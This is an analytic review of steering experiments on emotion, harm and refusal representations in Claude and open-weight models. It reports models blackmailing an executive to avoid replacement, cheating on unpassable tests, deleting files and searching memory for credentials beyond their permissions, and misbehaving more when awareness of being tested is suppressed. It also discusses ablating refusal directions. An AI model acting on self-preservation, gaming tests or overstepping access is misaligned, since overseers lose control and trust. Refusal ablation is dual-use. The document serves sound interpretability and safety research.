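While the support assistant is writing, the customer's anger is the other speaker's emotion. Ablating the present-speaker anger vector, perhaps to stop the assistant from snapping back, should therefore leave the model's representation of the customer's anger almost unchanged. Grovelling is a harder case because it expresses guilt or submission, so the relevant angle is between the vectors for the customer's anger and the assistant's guilt.

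### Where anger and apology overlap

The researchers tested the other-speaker vectors by adding them while the model answered "Hi, Claude," a message with no emotional content. These vectors often made the model reply as though the user had the emotion, whereas present-speaker vectors generally made it express the emotion itself. The researchers also identified the present-speaker vectors with the highest cosine similarity to each other-speaker vector.

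| Other speaker's emotion | Steered reply to the greeting | Nearest present-speaker vectors |
|---|---|---|
| Angry | Apologises | sorry 0.355, guilty 0.338, docile 0.332 |
| Afraid | Tells the user they are safe | valiant 0.268, paranoid 0.251, vigilant 0.219 |
| Nervous | Tells the user not to worry | impatient 0.331, grumpy 0.315, irritated 0.301 |
| Happy | Cheerful, with emoji | astonished 0.304, disgusted 0.291, horrified 0.270 |

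With the anger vector, the model wrote "I understand you're upset about the situation, and I apologize for the inconvenience". It acknowledged the anger and apologised, although the researchers had built the vector to represent only the other person's anger.

The table also shows that a cosine of about 0.3 is weak evidence of how the model will reply when steered. The vector for a nervous partner is closest to impatience and grumpiness, but the steered reply was reassuring. The vector for a happy partner is close to disgust and horror, but the reply was cheerful. For anger, the reply does match the nearby emotions. However, the paper prints only one sample per emotion, and some of the other samples make little sense. For example, steering towards a surprised partner produced a welcome to a luxury car dealership. The researchers also chose the emotions for the cosine comparison because steering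 had shown clear effects for them.

The greeting experiment is compatible with both a series arrangement, in which later layers produce the apology from a vector that represents only the other person's anger, and a shared arrangement, in which the vector already contains part of the apology. The vector's cosine of 0.355 with "sorry" suggests some sharing, but only 13% of its squared length lies along "sorry", so most of the vector represents something else.

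Splitting the vector into two parts and steering with each separately would help to show where the apology comes from. One part would be the vector's projection onto the space spanned by "sorry", "guilty", "docile" and similar present-speaker vectors, and the other would be the remainder. If the remainder alone still produced apologies, later layers would be computing the apology from the anger. If only the projection produced them, the apology would have been in the vector from the start. The published replies come from steering with the whole vector.

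*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) trained linear probes for models' assumptions about the user, such as that the user is seeking emotional support. Steering along the probes' directions to change these assumptions lowered the models' scores for social sycophancy, roughly their tendency to validate the user too much. This supports the idea that recognition contributes to the response, but the method would be wrong for the support assistant, because it would stop the grovelling by changing what the assistant assumes about the customer.

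The overlap between anger and apology might also come from the synthetic dialogues. The researchers assigned the emotions at random so that the assistant's guilt would average out of the vector for an angry human. But they warn that the model writing the dialogues may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions naturally went together. For example, when asked for a furious customer and a smug assistant, it may have written the assistant as somewhat apologetic.

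It wouldn't take an enormous leak to produce the whole effect. Suppose that anger and "sorry" are really at right angles, with unit vectors a and r, and that the average for angry humans picks up s units of "sorry" for every unit of anger. The vector becomes a + sr, and its cosine with r is

s / √(1 + s²)

which equals 0.355 when s = 0.38. A leak a little over a third as strong as the anger would therefore be enough. On the other hand, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote these dialogues, so a bias towards apologetic assistants in the data may reflect the same tendency that makes it apologise to real users.

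*World Properties without World Models* (2026) suggests a useful baseline. It represents emotional stories by averaging ordinary word vectors, which are the same in every context. These averages assigned stories to the right one of twelve emotions 41% to 51% of the time, compared with 8.3% for guessing, even though the stories were not allowed to name the emotion. The Tylenol result is harder to explain with word averages, since only a number changes. But the vector for an angry human on the assistant's turns is an average over the assistant's words, and if many of those words are apologies, a word average would reflect them too. Running the baseline on the dialogues would show how much of the overlap comes from wording.

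If we take the overlap at face value, ablating "sorry" would remove only the 13% of the anger signal calculated earlier for this cosine. But a developer would probably want to ablate guilt and docility as well. Removing all three vectors would take away 35% of the anger signal if they were at right angles, and about 18% if each pair had a cosine of 0.5. The smaller loss is more likely, because being sorry and feeling guilty are closely related.

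Ablating these present-speaker vectors could also make the model's replies less calming. Across the 171 emotions, more agitated other-speaker emotions tended to lie near calmer present-speaker vectors (r = −0.47). Pleasantness showed no such relation (r = 0.07). The researchers suggest that the model may be regulating the level of excitement in the conversation. The "docile" vector might contribute to that calming tone as well as to the grovelling.

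### Anger that the reply doesn't show

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for emotions that a speaker hides. They generated dialogues that first state a character's real emotion, then show the character displaying a different one in conversation. In one example, Cameron has just lost a third promotion and is privately desperate about medical bills, but calmly tells a coworker that the colleague who got the job will do well. They paired each of 15 hidden emotions with each of the other 14 as the displayed emotion, and generated 100 dialogues per pair, for a total of 21,000. As before, the vector for each hidden emotion is the average over the speaker's turns minus the average across emotions.

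These vectors activate mostly where the context implies an emotion that the speaker doesn't openly express, as when someone who has every reason to be angry insists "I am not angry". The researchers therefore call them emotion deflection vectors and don't interpret them as representing inner feelings. They overlap little with the story-based vectors for the same emotions. The anger deflection vector is more similar to the story vectors for "docile" and "hurt". But even after the researchers removed almost everything in the deflection vectors that lies in the space of the story vectors, about 80% of each one's length remained.

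Steering can make a speaker deny an emotion, or it can remove the emotion from the reply. In one prompt, David is afraid because Jack has threatened to kill him over a $30,000 debt. Adding the fear deflection vector made David deny the fear: "I'm not afraid. I'm a man." Subtracting the story-based fear vector made him say that he was "in a bit of a bind", but he still explained that he owed the money and that Jack was threatening to kill him. This second reply resembles what the support developer wants, because it describes the threat without expressing fear. Subtracting the corresponding anger vector worked badly, and a man furious about his wife's infidelity announced that he was very happy. These are single examples about a speaker's own emotion, and the prompts state the facts outright, so they are weak evidence about whether the model would still recognise someone else's emotion.

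The researchers also gave the model nine hostile messages about itself, such as "You're completely useless", and eight reports of injustice, such as a scammer taking a grandmother's life savings. The model typically answered the hostile messages very calmly, and during those replies the anger deflection vector was active but the ordinary anger vector was not. The reports of injustice didn't activate the deflection vector, and the model didn't hide its negative reaction to them.

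A calm answer to an insult therefore looks different inside the model from a calm answer to a polite question, which is a hopeful sign for developers who want the model to stay composed and still recognise the insult. But the deflection vector comes from speakers who conceal their own anger, so on the assistant's turn it most likely represents anger the assistant might have shown, not the customer's. It also activates on some strongly positive prompts, and the researchers can't explain why. If a developer removes the grovelling and a probe then finds more "anger" in the assistant's calmer replies, the probe could be detecting the assistant's own anger, the customer's anger or a deflected emotion, each of which has a different vector.

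### Other models

Attempts to repeat this work on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, have concentrated on the vectors from stories. In *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, Hollowell (2026) followed the original method closely. Hollowell had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 205,200 new stories and ran them through Gemma 2 27B, a Google model without assistant training. The main axis of variation again ran from unpleasant to pleasant emotions. It correlated with human ratings at 0.72, compared with 0.81 in Claude. A second axis, from calm to agitated, appeared only with the full set of 171 emotions and only in the later layers, so Hollowell doesn't count it as replicated.

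The test in this replication most relevant to recognition failed. Hollowell used twelve prompts that imply an emotion without naming it, and the matching vector never gave the highest reading at the user's last token. Some vectors gave higher readings than others regardless of the prompt. After Hollowell subtracted each vector's average, the right emotion was among the top 15 in all twelve cases. Hollowell introduced that correction after seeing the failure, and so treats the improved result only as a clue.

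Results can depend heavily on details of the method. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (Van der Ben, Baur and colleagues, 2026) extracted emotion vectors at every layer of two instruction-tuned models, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. According to Hollowell, its axis from calm to agitated correlated with human ratings at 0.17 to 0.21 with one set of stories and at 0.41 to 0.45 with another. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (Jeong, 2026) compared vectors for 21 emotions across twelve models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Hollowell cites it as showing that implementation choices can reduce the correlation between studies to 0.02 or 0.03.

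*Reproducing Emotion Vector Part I* repeats the first part of the Anthropic paper in Llama 3.1 8B, but that part ends before the two-speaker experiments. *Emotion Geometry in Open-Weight Language Models* studies a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model and reports only modest steering effects in a blackmail test. No known study replicates the two-speaker vectors or the deflection vectors in an open-weight model. The evidence that the two speakers' emotion vectors are nearly at right angles, and that anger is linked to apology, therefore comes from one model that outside researchers can't examine directly.

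In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) compare the user's emotion with the reply's in a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained probes to tell ten emotions apart. The best probe, at layer 11, was right 63.6% of the time, compared with 54.6% for a classifier that uses only word frequencies. They then had the model answer 200 emotional messages and measured how closely the messages and the replies aligned with the direction for the user's emotion. The average cosine fell from 0.239 for the messages to 0.125 for the replies. The drop was largest for furious users (0.269) and angry ones (0.229), while replies to grateful users aligned slightly more closely than the messages did.

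Despite this result, the model may still register the user's anger while it writes. If Llama also represents the other speaker's emotion along a separate direction, a direction for the user's own anger should give a low reading on a calm reply either way. Bollepally and colleagues also calculated these scores from the text of each reply without the user's message. Readings taken during the conversation tended to fall as well, but they used the same direction. Testing whether the anger was still available to the model would require an other-speaker vector for Llama, read on the tokens of the reply.

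Recognition may also have more than one stage. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports evidence that early layers detect whether a text is emotional, while middle and late layers identify which of eight emotions it expresses. An edit in the middle layers could therefore leave the support assistant able to tell that a customer is upset but unable to distinguish anger from fear. Testing only whether the assistant can tell that the customer is upset would not reveal this problem.

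### The missing test

Other researchers have steered either the emotion a model expresses or the emotion it perceives. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) finds directions that control the emotion in a model's writing. *Emotions Where Art Thou* (2025) trains a steering module that changes the emotion a model perceives in a text but preserves the text's meaning. The greeting experiment in Claude comes closer to linking the two, because Claude apologizes after the steering, but the steering adds anger that the greeting did not contain.

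To test whether a model's apology can be suppressed safely, researchers would need to give the model a message that really is angry, remove the apology by steering, and check whether the model still recognises the anger. Nobody seems to have published this experiment. Sofroniew and colleagues warn that suppressing all negative emotion representations might leave models unable to recognise situations that deserve concern, but their steering experiments don't test this for an angry user.

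Their vectors would make such a test fairly simple to run. The researchers could ablate "sorry", "guilty" and "docile" from the colon onwards, leave the customer's tokens alone, and read the other-speaker anger vector a few layers later. They could then check whether the assistant still calls a human for the customers who need one. For comparison, they could ablate a present-speaker vector that overlaps with the customer's anger about as much but is less related to apologising, such as "nervous", whose overlap is 0.302.

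If the three apology vectors have cosines of about 0.5 with one another, the ablation should lower the anger reading by about 18% from geometry alone. A much larger fall in the later layers would suggest that the model's representation of the customer's anger depends partly on the apology it is preparing, and that removing the apology also damages recognition.

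## Cases where steering changed how the model saw the situation

Steering has made Anthropic's models describe people, requests and threats differently from how the prompt presented them, although the test with an angry user is still missing. In most of these experiments, the researchers were testing whether a vector affects behaviour at all and seldom measured recognition separately, so it is often unclear whether the model lost a fact about the situation or only gave it less weight.

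### Emotions given to someone else

Sofroniew and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 "How does he feel?" without describing anyone, and started its reply with "He feels". Without steering, the model made up a frustrated man with a slumped posture. The researchers then added emotion vectors to the tokens of the reply, up to and including "He feels", at a strength of 0.5, meaning that the added vector was half as long as the average residual stream activation. With the angry vector, the model described a man with clenched fists and bared teeth. With the desperate vector, it described a man who had called 58 times and was threatening suicide. Each of the twelve vectors tested made its own emotion word more likely and the other emotion words less likely.

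A vector that changes the emotion in a model's own replies can also change the emotion it attributes to someone else. A developer who subtracts such a vector to make a support assistant less agitated might also make it describe the customer as less agitated. This experiment can't show that, because the prompt didn't describe a man. The model had no emotion to recognize, so it made one up, and the steering determined which. When the researchers asked "What just happened?" under the same vectors, the model still answered that it had no context. A better test would be to describe a man smashing a plate, steer the model towards calm, and ask it both what he did and how he feels. If it said that he smashed a plate but called him content, the steering would have removed its recognition of his emotion but not of the event.

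### Fraud as a delight

The same researchers tested whether emotion vectors affect what the model prefers to do. They wrote descriptions of 64 activities, from "be trusted with something important to someone" to helping to defraud elderly people, and had the model choose between pairs of them. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. They then steered on the tokens of half the activities, in the middle layers and at a strength of 0.5. The "blissful" vector raised the ratings of the steered activities by an average of 212 points, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by an average of 303.

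The model may have liked the same activity more, or it may no longer have recognized which activity it was choosing. To test this, the researchers asked the model to describe what it is like to help defraud elderly people of their savings, again steering on the tokens that name the activity.

| Strength | Blissful vector | Hostile vector |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Refuses, and offers to help protect seniors from scams | Refuses |
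| 0.3 | Calls the fraud "a delightful and heartwarming activity" | Refuses, and warns that fraud is a felony |
| 0.5 | Celebrates brightening someone's day, with no mention of fraud | Insults the user over an unnamed accusation |

At a steering strength of 0.3, the model steered with the blissful vector still named the fraud but no longer expressed its harm, which normally triggers the refusal. With the hostile vector at the same strength, the model still expressed the harm, so the loss depended on the direction of the edit as well as its size. At 0.5, the model lost the topic under both vectors. Much the same happened with a harmless activity, explaining science in simple terms, which became a sunny stroll under the blissful vector and a stream of abuse under the hostile one. The researchers conclude that strong steering may confuse the model or degrade its perception of the input.

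The preference experiment also used a steering strength of 0.5, so some of the change in ratings may come from the model choosing between an option it perceived clearly and one it perceived only as vaguely pleasant or unpleasant. This can't explain all of the change, because across 35 vectors, the effect of steering correlated strongly with how well each vector's activity without steering predicted the model's preferences (r = 0.85).

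These strengths are also larger than they look, because the researchers steered at several layers and the residual stream keeps what each layer adds. Suppose they steered at four layers, the four vectors point the same way, and the original activation is at right angles to them with length 1. At strength s, the stream ends up with a steering component of 4s. After normalisation, the original content shrinks by a factor of

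1 / √(1 + (4s)²)

The loss is 7% at a steering strength of 0.1, 36% at 0.3 and 55% at 0.5. The true number of layers may differ, but steering that looks modest at one layer can displace much of what the model has computed about the text.

The researchers could have tested whether the model still recognized the harm at 0.3 by keeping the edit in place and asking who loses money and whether the activity is legal. Correct answers would mean that the model still had this information but didn't use it in its blissful description.

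### Blackmail and impossible tests

In the blackmail test, the model plays Alex, an AI assistant with access to a company's emails. Alex learns that a new system will soon replace it, that an executive named Kyle controls the transition, and that Kyle is having an affair. Sofroniew and colleagues used an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the final version so often suspects a test that it never blackmails anyone in this scenario.

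Without steering, the model blackmailed Kyle in 22% of runs. Steering towards calm at a strength of 0.05 reduced the rate to 0%, as did steering away from desperation. Steering towards desperation raised it to 72%, and steering away from calm to 66%.

In one run with calm suppressed, the model wrote that it was "literally BLACKMAILING someone to avoid being MURDERED". Steering had made the threat seem greater to the model, which treated the replacement of a piece of software as a killing, but it still recognised its own wrongdoing.

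Suppressing nervousness also increased blackmail, and the model then expressed few moral reservations. The unsteered model usually showed some concern about the ethics when it blackmailed Kyle. With nervousness suppressed, it calmly argued that the blackmail was "ethically justified", partly because preserving marriages from infidelity has moral value. A model that had stopped recognizing the moral question would have had no reason to argue about it, so the model still seems to have had the objection but given it less weight. This interpretation rests on one transcript, and a model can repeat moral vocabulary without using it to decide anything. A developer might well try a nervousness vector to stop an assistant from grovelling, but this result suggests that nervousness can also support caution.

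The 0% blackmail rate under calm steering is harder to interpret. Steering might have kept the model from recognizing its leverage over Kyle, or it might have left that recognition intact and removed the pressure to use it. It might also have increased the model's suspicion that the emails were a test, which would prevent blackmail just as it does in the final version. Asking the model when the replacement happens, who can stop it, and what Alex knows about Kyle would help separate these explanations. Measuring the model's suspicion of a test at the same points with and without steering would help with the last one.

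Steering may also change how a model interprets what the user wants. The researchers gave the model programming tasks whose tests no honest solution can pass. On one task, the unsteered model cheated in 30% of runs. Steering towards desperation or away from calm at a strength of 0.05 raised this to 100%, and steering the opposite way reduced it to 0%. With calm suppressed, the model wrote, "what if I'm supposed to CHEAT?", apparently treating the unreasonable test as a hint. With desperation added, it cheated in a similar way but wrote in a composed tone, so reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal what the steering had changed.

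### Peaceful models that delete files

Steering a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, toward calm did not make it safer. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model describes steering experiments on destructive actions during programming, such as deleting files the user hadn't asked it to delete or changing a live database when the user had only asked a diagnostic question. The researchers took real internal sessions in which an earlier version of the model had taken such actions, cut each session off just before the destructive action, and let the model continue under steering.

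Steering with vectors for positive emotions such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" made the model deliberate less often before acting and take more destructive actions. Vectors for frustration, paranoia, and character traits such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" had the opposite effect. Without steering, positive emotion vectors were also more active before destructive actions than before comparable turns in which the model stopped to think.

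Anthropic suggests that positive emotions push the model to act now, while negative ones make it stop and consider the risk. That would also fit the blackmail results for nervousness. But calm reduced blackmail, which doesn't fit. The difference may come from the tasks, since blackmail takes a plan and a motive, while the model can delete the wrong file simply by not stopping. This is a guess, because the two experiments also used different models.

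On Anthropic's account, the peaceful model may still have all its information about the risk but skip the step of recalling it. Researchers could test this by making the steered model write out its thoughts before it acts. If the thoughts mention the danger, the model had kept the information but not used it. If they don't, the steering probably impaired the model's recognition of the danger, or at least its ability to retrieve what it had recognised.

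Another experiment in the same card comes closer to separating the two. In one session, the model lacked the credentials to sign a code change and searched the memory of a running process for them. During the search, an SAE feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. Suppressing this feature reduced the searching because the model no longer considered that approach and carried on by ordinary means. Moderately strengthening the feature also reduced the searching, but in this case the model stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

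Suppression and amplification produced the same drop in credential searches but different refusal rates. Suppression removed the dangerous idea and apparently the warning too, while amplification strengthened the warning. In some other settings, moderate amplification increased the bad behaviour, and stronger amplification led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the feature represents both the forbidden action and its badness, so a little amplification can make the model consider the action and more can make it reject the action.

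A model can recognise a transgression and still commit it. The feature was already active during the unsteered search, and Anthropic reports that features indicating some awareness of danger or rule-breaking are often active when Claude Mythos Preview oversteps in this way.

### Suppressing recognition of a test

Safety researchers sometimes want to remove a model's recognition of the trigger, as when the trigger is the appearance of a test. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, a problem known as evaluation awareness. To estimate how much this matters, researchers suppress the model's representation of being tested and see whether it behaves worse. Ideally, the edit would stop the model from recognising the test without changing anything else it knows.

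Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Sonnet 4.5 describes the first of these experiments. The researchers chose ten SAE features related to fiction, simulation or suspicious content. They also chose four vectors derived from contrasting sentences, such as one about an AI undergoing testing and one about an AI having a conversation. They steered against each feature and vector at every token, and compared the results with steering against random SAE features of the same size.

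| Test | Unsteered runs that mention a test | Misaligned actions, unsteered | Misaligned actions, awareness suppressed | Older Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunities for misconduct (100 prompts) | Over 80% | 0% | Up to 8–9% | About 11% |
| Research sabotage (50 prompts) | 100% | 0% | Up to a few per cent | Over 40% |
| Financial crimes | 10% | 0% | 0% | |

Ten random features produced no misaligned actions on the first test, so disturbance alone doesn't explain the increase there. But 8–9% is the highest result among fourteen vectors, and most of the others gave 0–5%. The researchers also adjusted the strengths by hand to make the effects as visible as possible without garbling the text. An earlier snapshot of the model was more sensitive, and in some cases it misbehaved more often than Claude Sonnet 4.

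The transcripts suggest that the edits affected more than one thing. In one scenario, the model had access to user data marked "Do Not Use". Without steering, it left the data alone. When the researchers suppressed a feature for fake or suspicious content, the model trained on the data and wrote that it was "explicitly violating the data governance policy", so it still recognised the rule. In another scenario, the unsteered model identified a story about a polluting mine as a test and declined to take part. The steered model kept the facts but gave them less weight, reporting 47 poisoned patients and calling the effects on health "a manageable trade-off".

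A third case is harder to interpret. With the testing vector suppressed, the model deleted incriminating files without reasoning about whether it should. Anthropic suggests that the edit may have put the model into a mode in which it takes every available action without considering the ethics, or may have damaged its reasoning. The results with random features make general damage less likely, but they can't rule out damage specific to this direction. The unsteered model may have held back because it suspected a test, though it didn't mention one in this scenario.

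Without steering, features for evaluation awareness only weakly predicted which of the earlier snapshot's runs would go wrong. So although suppressing these features can change behaviour, they explain little of the ordinary variation between runs.

Mentioning a test is a response to recognising one, and steering can stop the mention without stopping the recognition. This may have happened in Claude Opus 4.6. The blogger thezvi reports in *Claude Opus 4.6* that Anthropic found steering reduced the model's spoken awareness of tests but had little effect on its unspoken awareness. If so, the steering was designed to remove recognition but mostly removed the model's mention of it.

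Suppressing Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested also made it somewhat more willing to help with misuse. This could mean that the model would be less careful with real users than it is in tests. Alternatively, asking whether a situation is a test may be part of how the model recognises misuse, as Anthropic suggests in a passage thezvi quotes. If so, the edit damaged an ability the model also uses outside tests, and the experiment overstates how badly it would behave there. thezvi remarks that this shouldn't be hard to check. Researchers could suppress the awareness vectors and have the model sort real users' requests into legitimate and harmful ones. If it sorted them less accurately, the edit would be removing more than the recognition of tests.

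Anthropic used better-matched controls for Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers built three vectors from paired prompts about being tested, being monitored, and behaving differently when observed. The control pairs had a similar structure but no bearing on safety, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. The researchers steered at a strength of 0.1, roughly the highest possible before the model's output began to degrade. Misaligned behaviour rose moderately in an early version of the model, mainly because it cooperated more with misuse. Deception scores rose only slightly, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10. The steered model still misbehaved less than unsteered Claude Opus 4.6 or Claude Sonnet 4.6.

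The Mythos Preview researchers also looked for unspoken awareness with a tool that translates the model's activations into short descriptions in ordinary language. In simulated audits, 7.6% of the model's turns showed some awareness of a test, and in most of those the model didn't mention it. In 465 real programming sessions, only seven of about 2,700 turns showed any. Applying this tool to the steered runs would show whether the vectors removed the awareness or just the remarks about it, but the published steering results track only the remarks.

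Steering results for later models are mixed. Suppressing awareness reportedly increased deception more in Claude Opus 4.7 than in earlier models. Anthropic reports that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5, released in June 2026, can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has so far had only modest effects on the model's behaviour.

### Strength, layer and token position

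Stronger steering does more damage to the model's reading of its input, as the fraud descriptions show, but no single strength is safe in every case. The model still refused to describe the fraud at a strength of 0.1, while 0.05 was enough to transform its behaviour in the blackmail test. These strengths aren't directly comparable, because the researchers steered a short phrase in the first case and the whole evaluation in the second, and a small push at every token of a long document can add up.

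The effect of steering also depends on the layer. Sofroniew and colleagues could predict the model's preferences from the blissful and hostile vectors about equally well across layers, but steering with those vectors had a strong effect only in the middle layers. They suggest that attention heads there read the emotional tone of each option from its tokens. If so, steering the same tokens at a later layer would come too late to affect the choice, although a probe at that layer would still detect the emotion.

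Token position should matter for a similar reason. Steering on the customer's words changes what later tokens can retrieve about them, so we expect steering on the description of a situation to alter the model's perception more than steering that starts at the reply, which leaves that information unchanged.

The fraud experiment is the best evidence that steering can change how the model sees a situation. The researchers steered only the tokens that named the activity, and the model then described a crime as a kindness. By contrast, the frightened debtor in the dialogues about hidden emotions still mentioned the debt and the death threat after the researchers subtracted fear from his reply. But subtracting anger from another reply made a betrayed husband say he was very happy, and in "How does he feel?" the man's emotion came entirely from steering the reply. The blackmail and evaluation-awareness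 experiments steered the situation and the reply together, so their results don't show which edits had the effect.

No experiment described here compares adding a vector to the text describing the situation with adding the same vector to the reply, while keeping the model, layer and strength fixed. The blackmail test would suit this comparison well. Researchers could add the calm vector only to the emails in some runs and only to the model's own writing in others, then ask the model the same questions about Kyle and the deadline. Until someone does this, the case for steering only the reply rests mainly on how attention works, with a few examples in support.

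This advice is harder to apply to models that reason before answering. Their reasoning comes after the user's message, so it counts as part of the reply, but it often restates the situation, and the final answer depends on that restatement. If steering only the reply makes the support assistant begin its reasoning with "the customer seems a little confused" about a furious message, the steering has still changed what the assistant responds to.

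## Recognising harm and refusing to help

Researchers have studied the recognition and refusal of harmful requests more closely than any other pair of recognition and response. Developers may want to weaken refusal because models also refuse harmless requests, but a model that refuses less should still recognise which requests are harmful.

### One direction for refusal

Arditi and colleagues found a direction that controlled refusal in each of 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Ablating it made the models answer harmful instructions they had almost always refused, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. In one example, the steered Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

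The steering may have produced this reply by making the model register yoga as dangerous, or by making it start refusing and then supply the usual reason for a refusal. The contrast used to find the direction can't show which happened, because the models refused nearly all the harmful instructions and answered nearly all the harmless ones. The difference in means therefore contains both harm and refusal, just as the support company's chat logs mix anger with grovelling. Arditi and colleagues acknowledged that their direction might represent "harm" or "danger", and other researchers often used it to measure harmfulness.

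One of the paper's results hinted that harmfulness and refusal are separate signals. Adding a certain meaningless string to harmful requests stopped a small Qwen model from refusing and strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Earlier work cited in the paper had found that such strings barely changed a model's representation of harmfulness.

### Two token positions

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, looked at cases where a model's refusals don't match the harmfulness of the requests. Chat software adds a few template tokens after the user's request to mark where the user's turn ends and the reply begins. When the researchers left those tokens out, the models refused harmful requests much less often. This suggested that refusal forms partly on the template tokens, so the researchers recorded activations at the last token of the request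 and the last token of the template.

They then defined two clusters of activations using the requests that a model had handled correctly, one for harmful requests it refused and one for harmless requests it accepted. The requests it had handled incorrectly were the informative cases.

| Mistake | Nearer cluster at the end of the request | Nearer cluster at the end of the template |
|---|---|---|
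| Answering a harmful request | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Refusing a harmless request | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

The activations group by harmfulness at the end of the request, whatever the model does next, but at the end of the template they group by what the model is about to do. The researchers also checked neighbouring tokens, and the last token of the request was the only one where the activations for both kinds of mistake grouped by harmfulness in every model.

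The researchers point out another explanation, which the clusters alone can't rule out. The activations at the end of the template might still represent harmfulness, but incorrectly, if the model misclassifies some requests and responds accordingly.

To test the idea by steering, Zhao and colleagues defined a harmfulness direction as the difference between the centres of the harmful and harmless clusters at the end of the request. They report that its cosine similarity with the refusal direction is only about 0.1 in Llama 2, so ablating the refusal direction would leave 99% of the harm signal along its original direction. But adding either direction makes the models refuse harmless requests, so we can't tell what each direction represents by counting refusals.

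### The reply inversion test

The researchers solved this by asking a question that a model should answer in agreement if it recognises harm. They described what the user wants, asked whether the prompt could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. A direction that represents harm should push the answer towards "Certainly", while a direction that only produces refusal words should push it towards "No".

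| Request | Unsteered answer | Steering along harmfulness | Adding refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | No | Certainly, after adding harmfulness | No |
| Making a bomb | Certainly | No, after subtracting harmfulness | No |

The bomb request gives stronger evidence about refusal than the cake request. The model already answers "No" for the cake without steering, so a vector with no effect would give the same result. For the bomb, adding the refusal direction changed the answer to "No", the opposite of what would happen if the model perceived more harm. The refusal direction therefore seems to promote refusing words without making the request look more harmful.

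One reader objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, since a model that truly refused would decline to answer. The result might then show that the direction had failed to produce refusal here. The authors replied that the "refusal direction" is named mainly for its effect. Steering along it makes the model decline or produce other words with a refusing meaning, depending on the context, and this may be shallower than a true refusal. If the prompt didn't require one of two answers, they would expect the model to sometimes ignore the question and decline.

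This reply is encouraging for anyone who wants to remove refusal, since editing a signal for particular words should do little damage to recognition. But it also means the test has the same weakness as other direct questions about a trigger, because the steering makes the model more likely to say the word that would deny the harm. Neutral answers such as "A" and "B", with their meanings swapped in half the runs, would avoid this problem.

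The evidence for the harmfulness direction also varies between models. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, repeated that part of the test and flipped 33% of replies in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a first run flipped 23%. In a second run, with the steering vector matched in length to a random control, the harmfulness direction flipped no replies and instead pushed them towards "safe".

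### Moral judgement after ablation

The reply inversion test adds refusal, but a developer suppressing refusal needs to know the effect of removing it. Reblitz-Richardson tested removal in three models by editing the weights at one layer so that its components could no longer write the refusal direction. The edited models then judged 48 moral scenarios by choosing between fixed answers.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before and after | Correct judgements out of 48, before and after |
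|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5%, 0% | 36, 38 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100%, 0% | 42, 39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 90%, 47.5% | 36, 29 |

In OLMo and Qwen, the edit eliminated refusals, and it changed moral judgement no more than ablating random directions did. In Llama, it removed only about half of the refusals and reduced the number of correct moral judgements by seven, while random ablations of the same size left accuracy almost unchanged. Llama's judgement also worsened before its refusals fell much. At half strength, the edit reduced the number of correct judgements by four, but the model still refused 90% of the harmful requests.

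Probes would have missed the damage, because they still detected moral content with 100% accuracy in all three models after the edit. Llama therefore still had the information but used it less well.

Another experiment suggests why Llama differs. Reblitz-Richardson took pairs of similar requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help keeping honest records, and copied part of the activations from one request to the other to measure how much that part contributed to the model's refusal and judgement signals. In OLMo, copying 16 directions of moral content transferred 66% of the full effect on judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal. Copying a single harm direction transferred 33% of the effect on refusal, so OLMo's refusals seem to depend on a narrow harm signal and little other moral content. In Llama, copying the moral content transferred 79% of the effect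 on judgement and 85% of the effect on refusal.

Llama's refusals and moral judgements therefore seem to share much of their input, and a refusal direction extracted from such a model probably contains some of what they share. The evidence is limited because the OLMo experiment used only 42 pairs and a confidence interval for the gap between judgement and refusal includes zero.

OLMo learned to represent moral content before it learned to refuse, which may explain why recognition and refusal can be separated. Published checkpoints from throughout its training show that its moral directions had settled by the end of pretraining, during which it learned only to predict text. Later training rotated these directions once, by about 40 degrees. Training the model as an assistant also added a refusal direction that is mostly new, with a cosine of only 0.155 with its closest counterpart in the pretrained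 model.

The effect of ablation also depends on the method. When Reblitz-Richardson removed OLMo's refusal direction from the activations at one layer, instead of editing the weights, refusal did not disappear. Of 100 harmful requests, the model answered 17 it had previously refused and refused 33 it had previously answered, while removing random directions changed none of its decisions. In the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B, no single direction removed refusal. The best one changed 4% of decisions without making the text incoherent.

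Judging a written scenario also differs from recognising harm in a request the model is about to answer. None of these studies ran a closer test, which would be to ablate refusal and then ask the model the reply inversion question with neutral answers.

### Why the layer matters

Chua and colleagues computed the harmfulness and refusal directions at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The two are most similar around layer 12, where they are hard to tell apart, and nearly orthogonal around layer 27. Reblitz-Richardson edited Llama at layer 13, close to where the directions are most similar. In Qwen2.5-7B, the cosine similarity between the two directions stays between 0.05 and 0.17 through most of the network, with no comparable peak in the middle, and the edit at layer 14 did little damage to the model's judgement.

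The overlap may therefore explain some of Llama's loss of moral judgement. But two models are too few to establish a pattern, and moral judgement is broader than recognising a harmful request. If the explanation is right, removing refusal from Llama's later layers should impair its judgement less.

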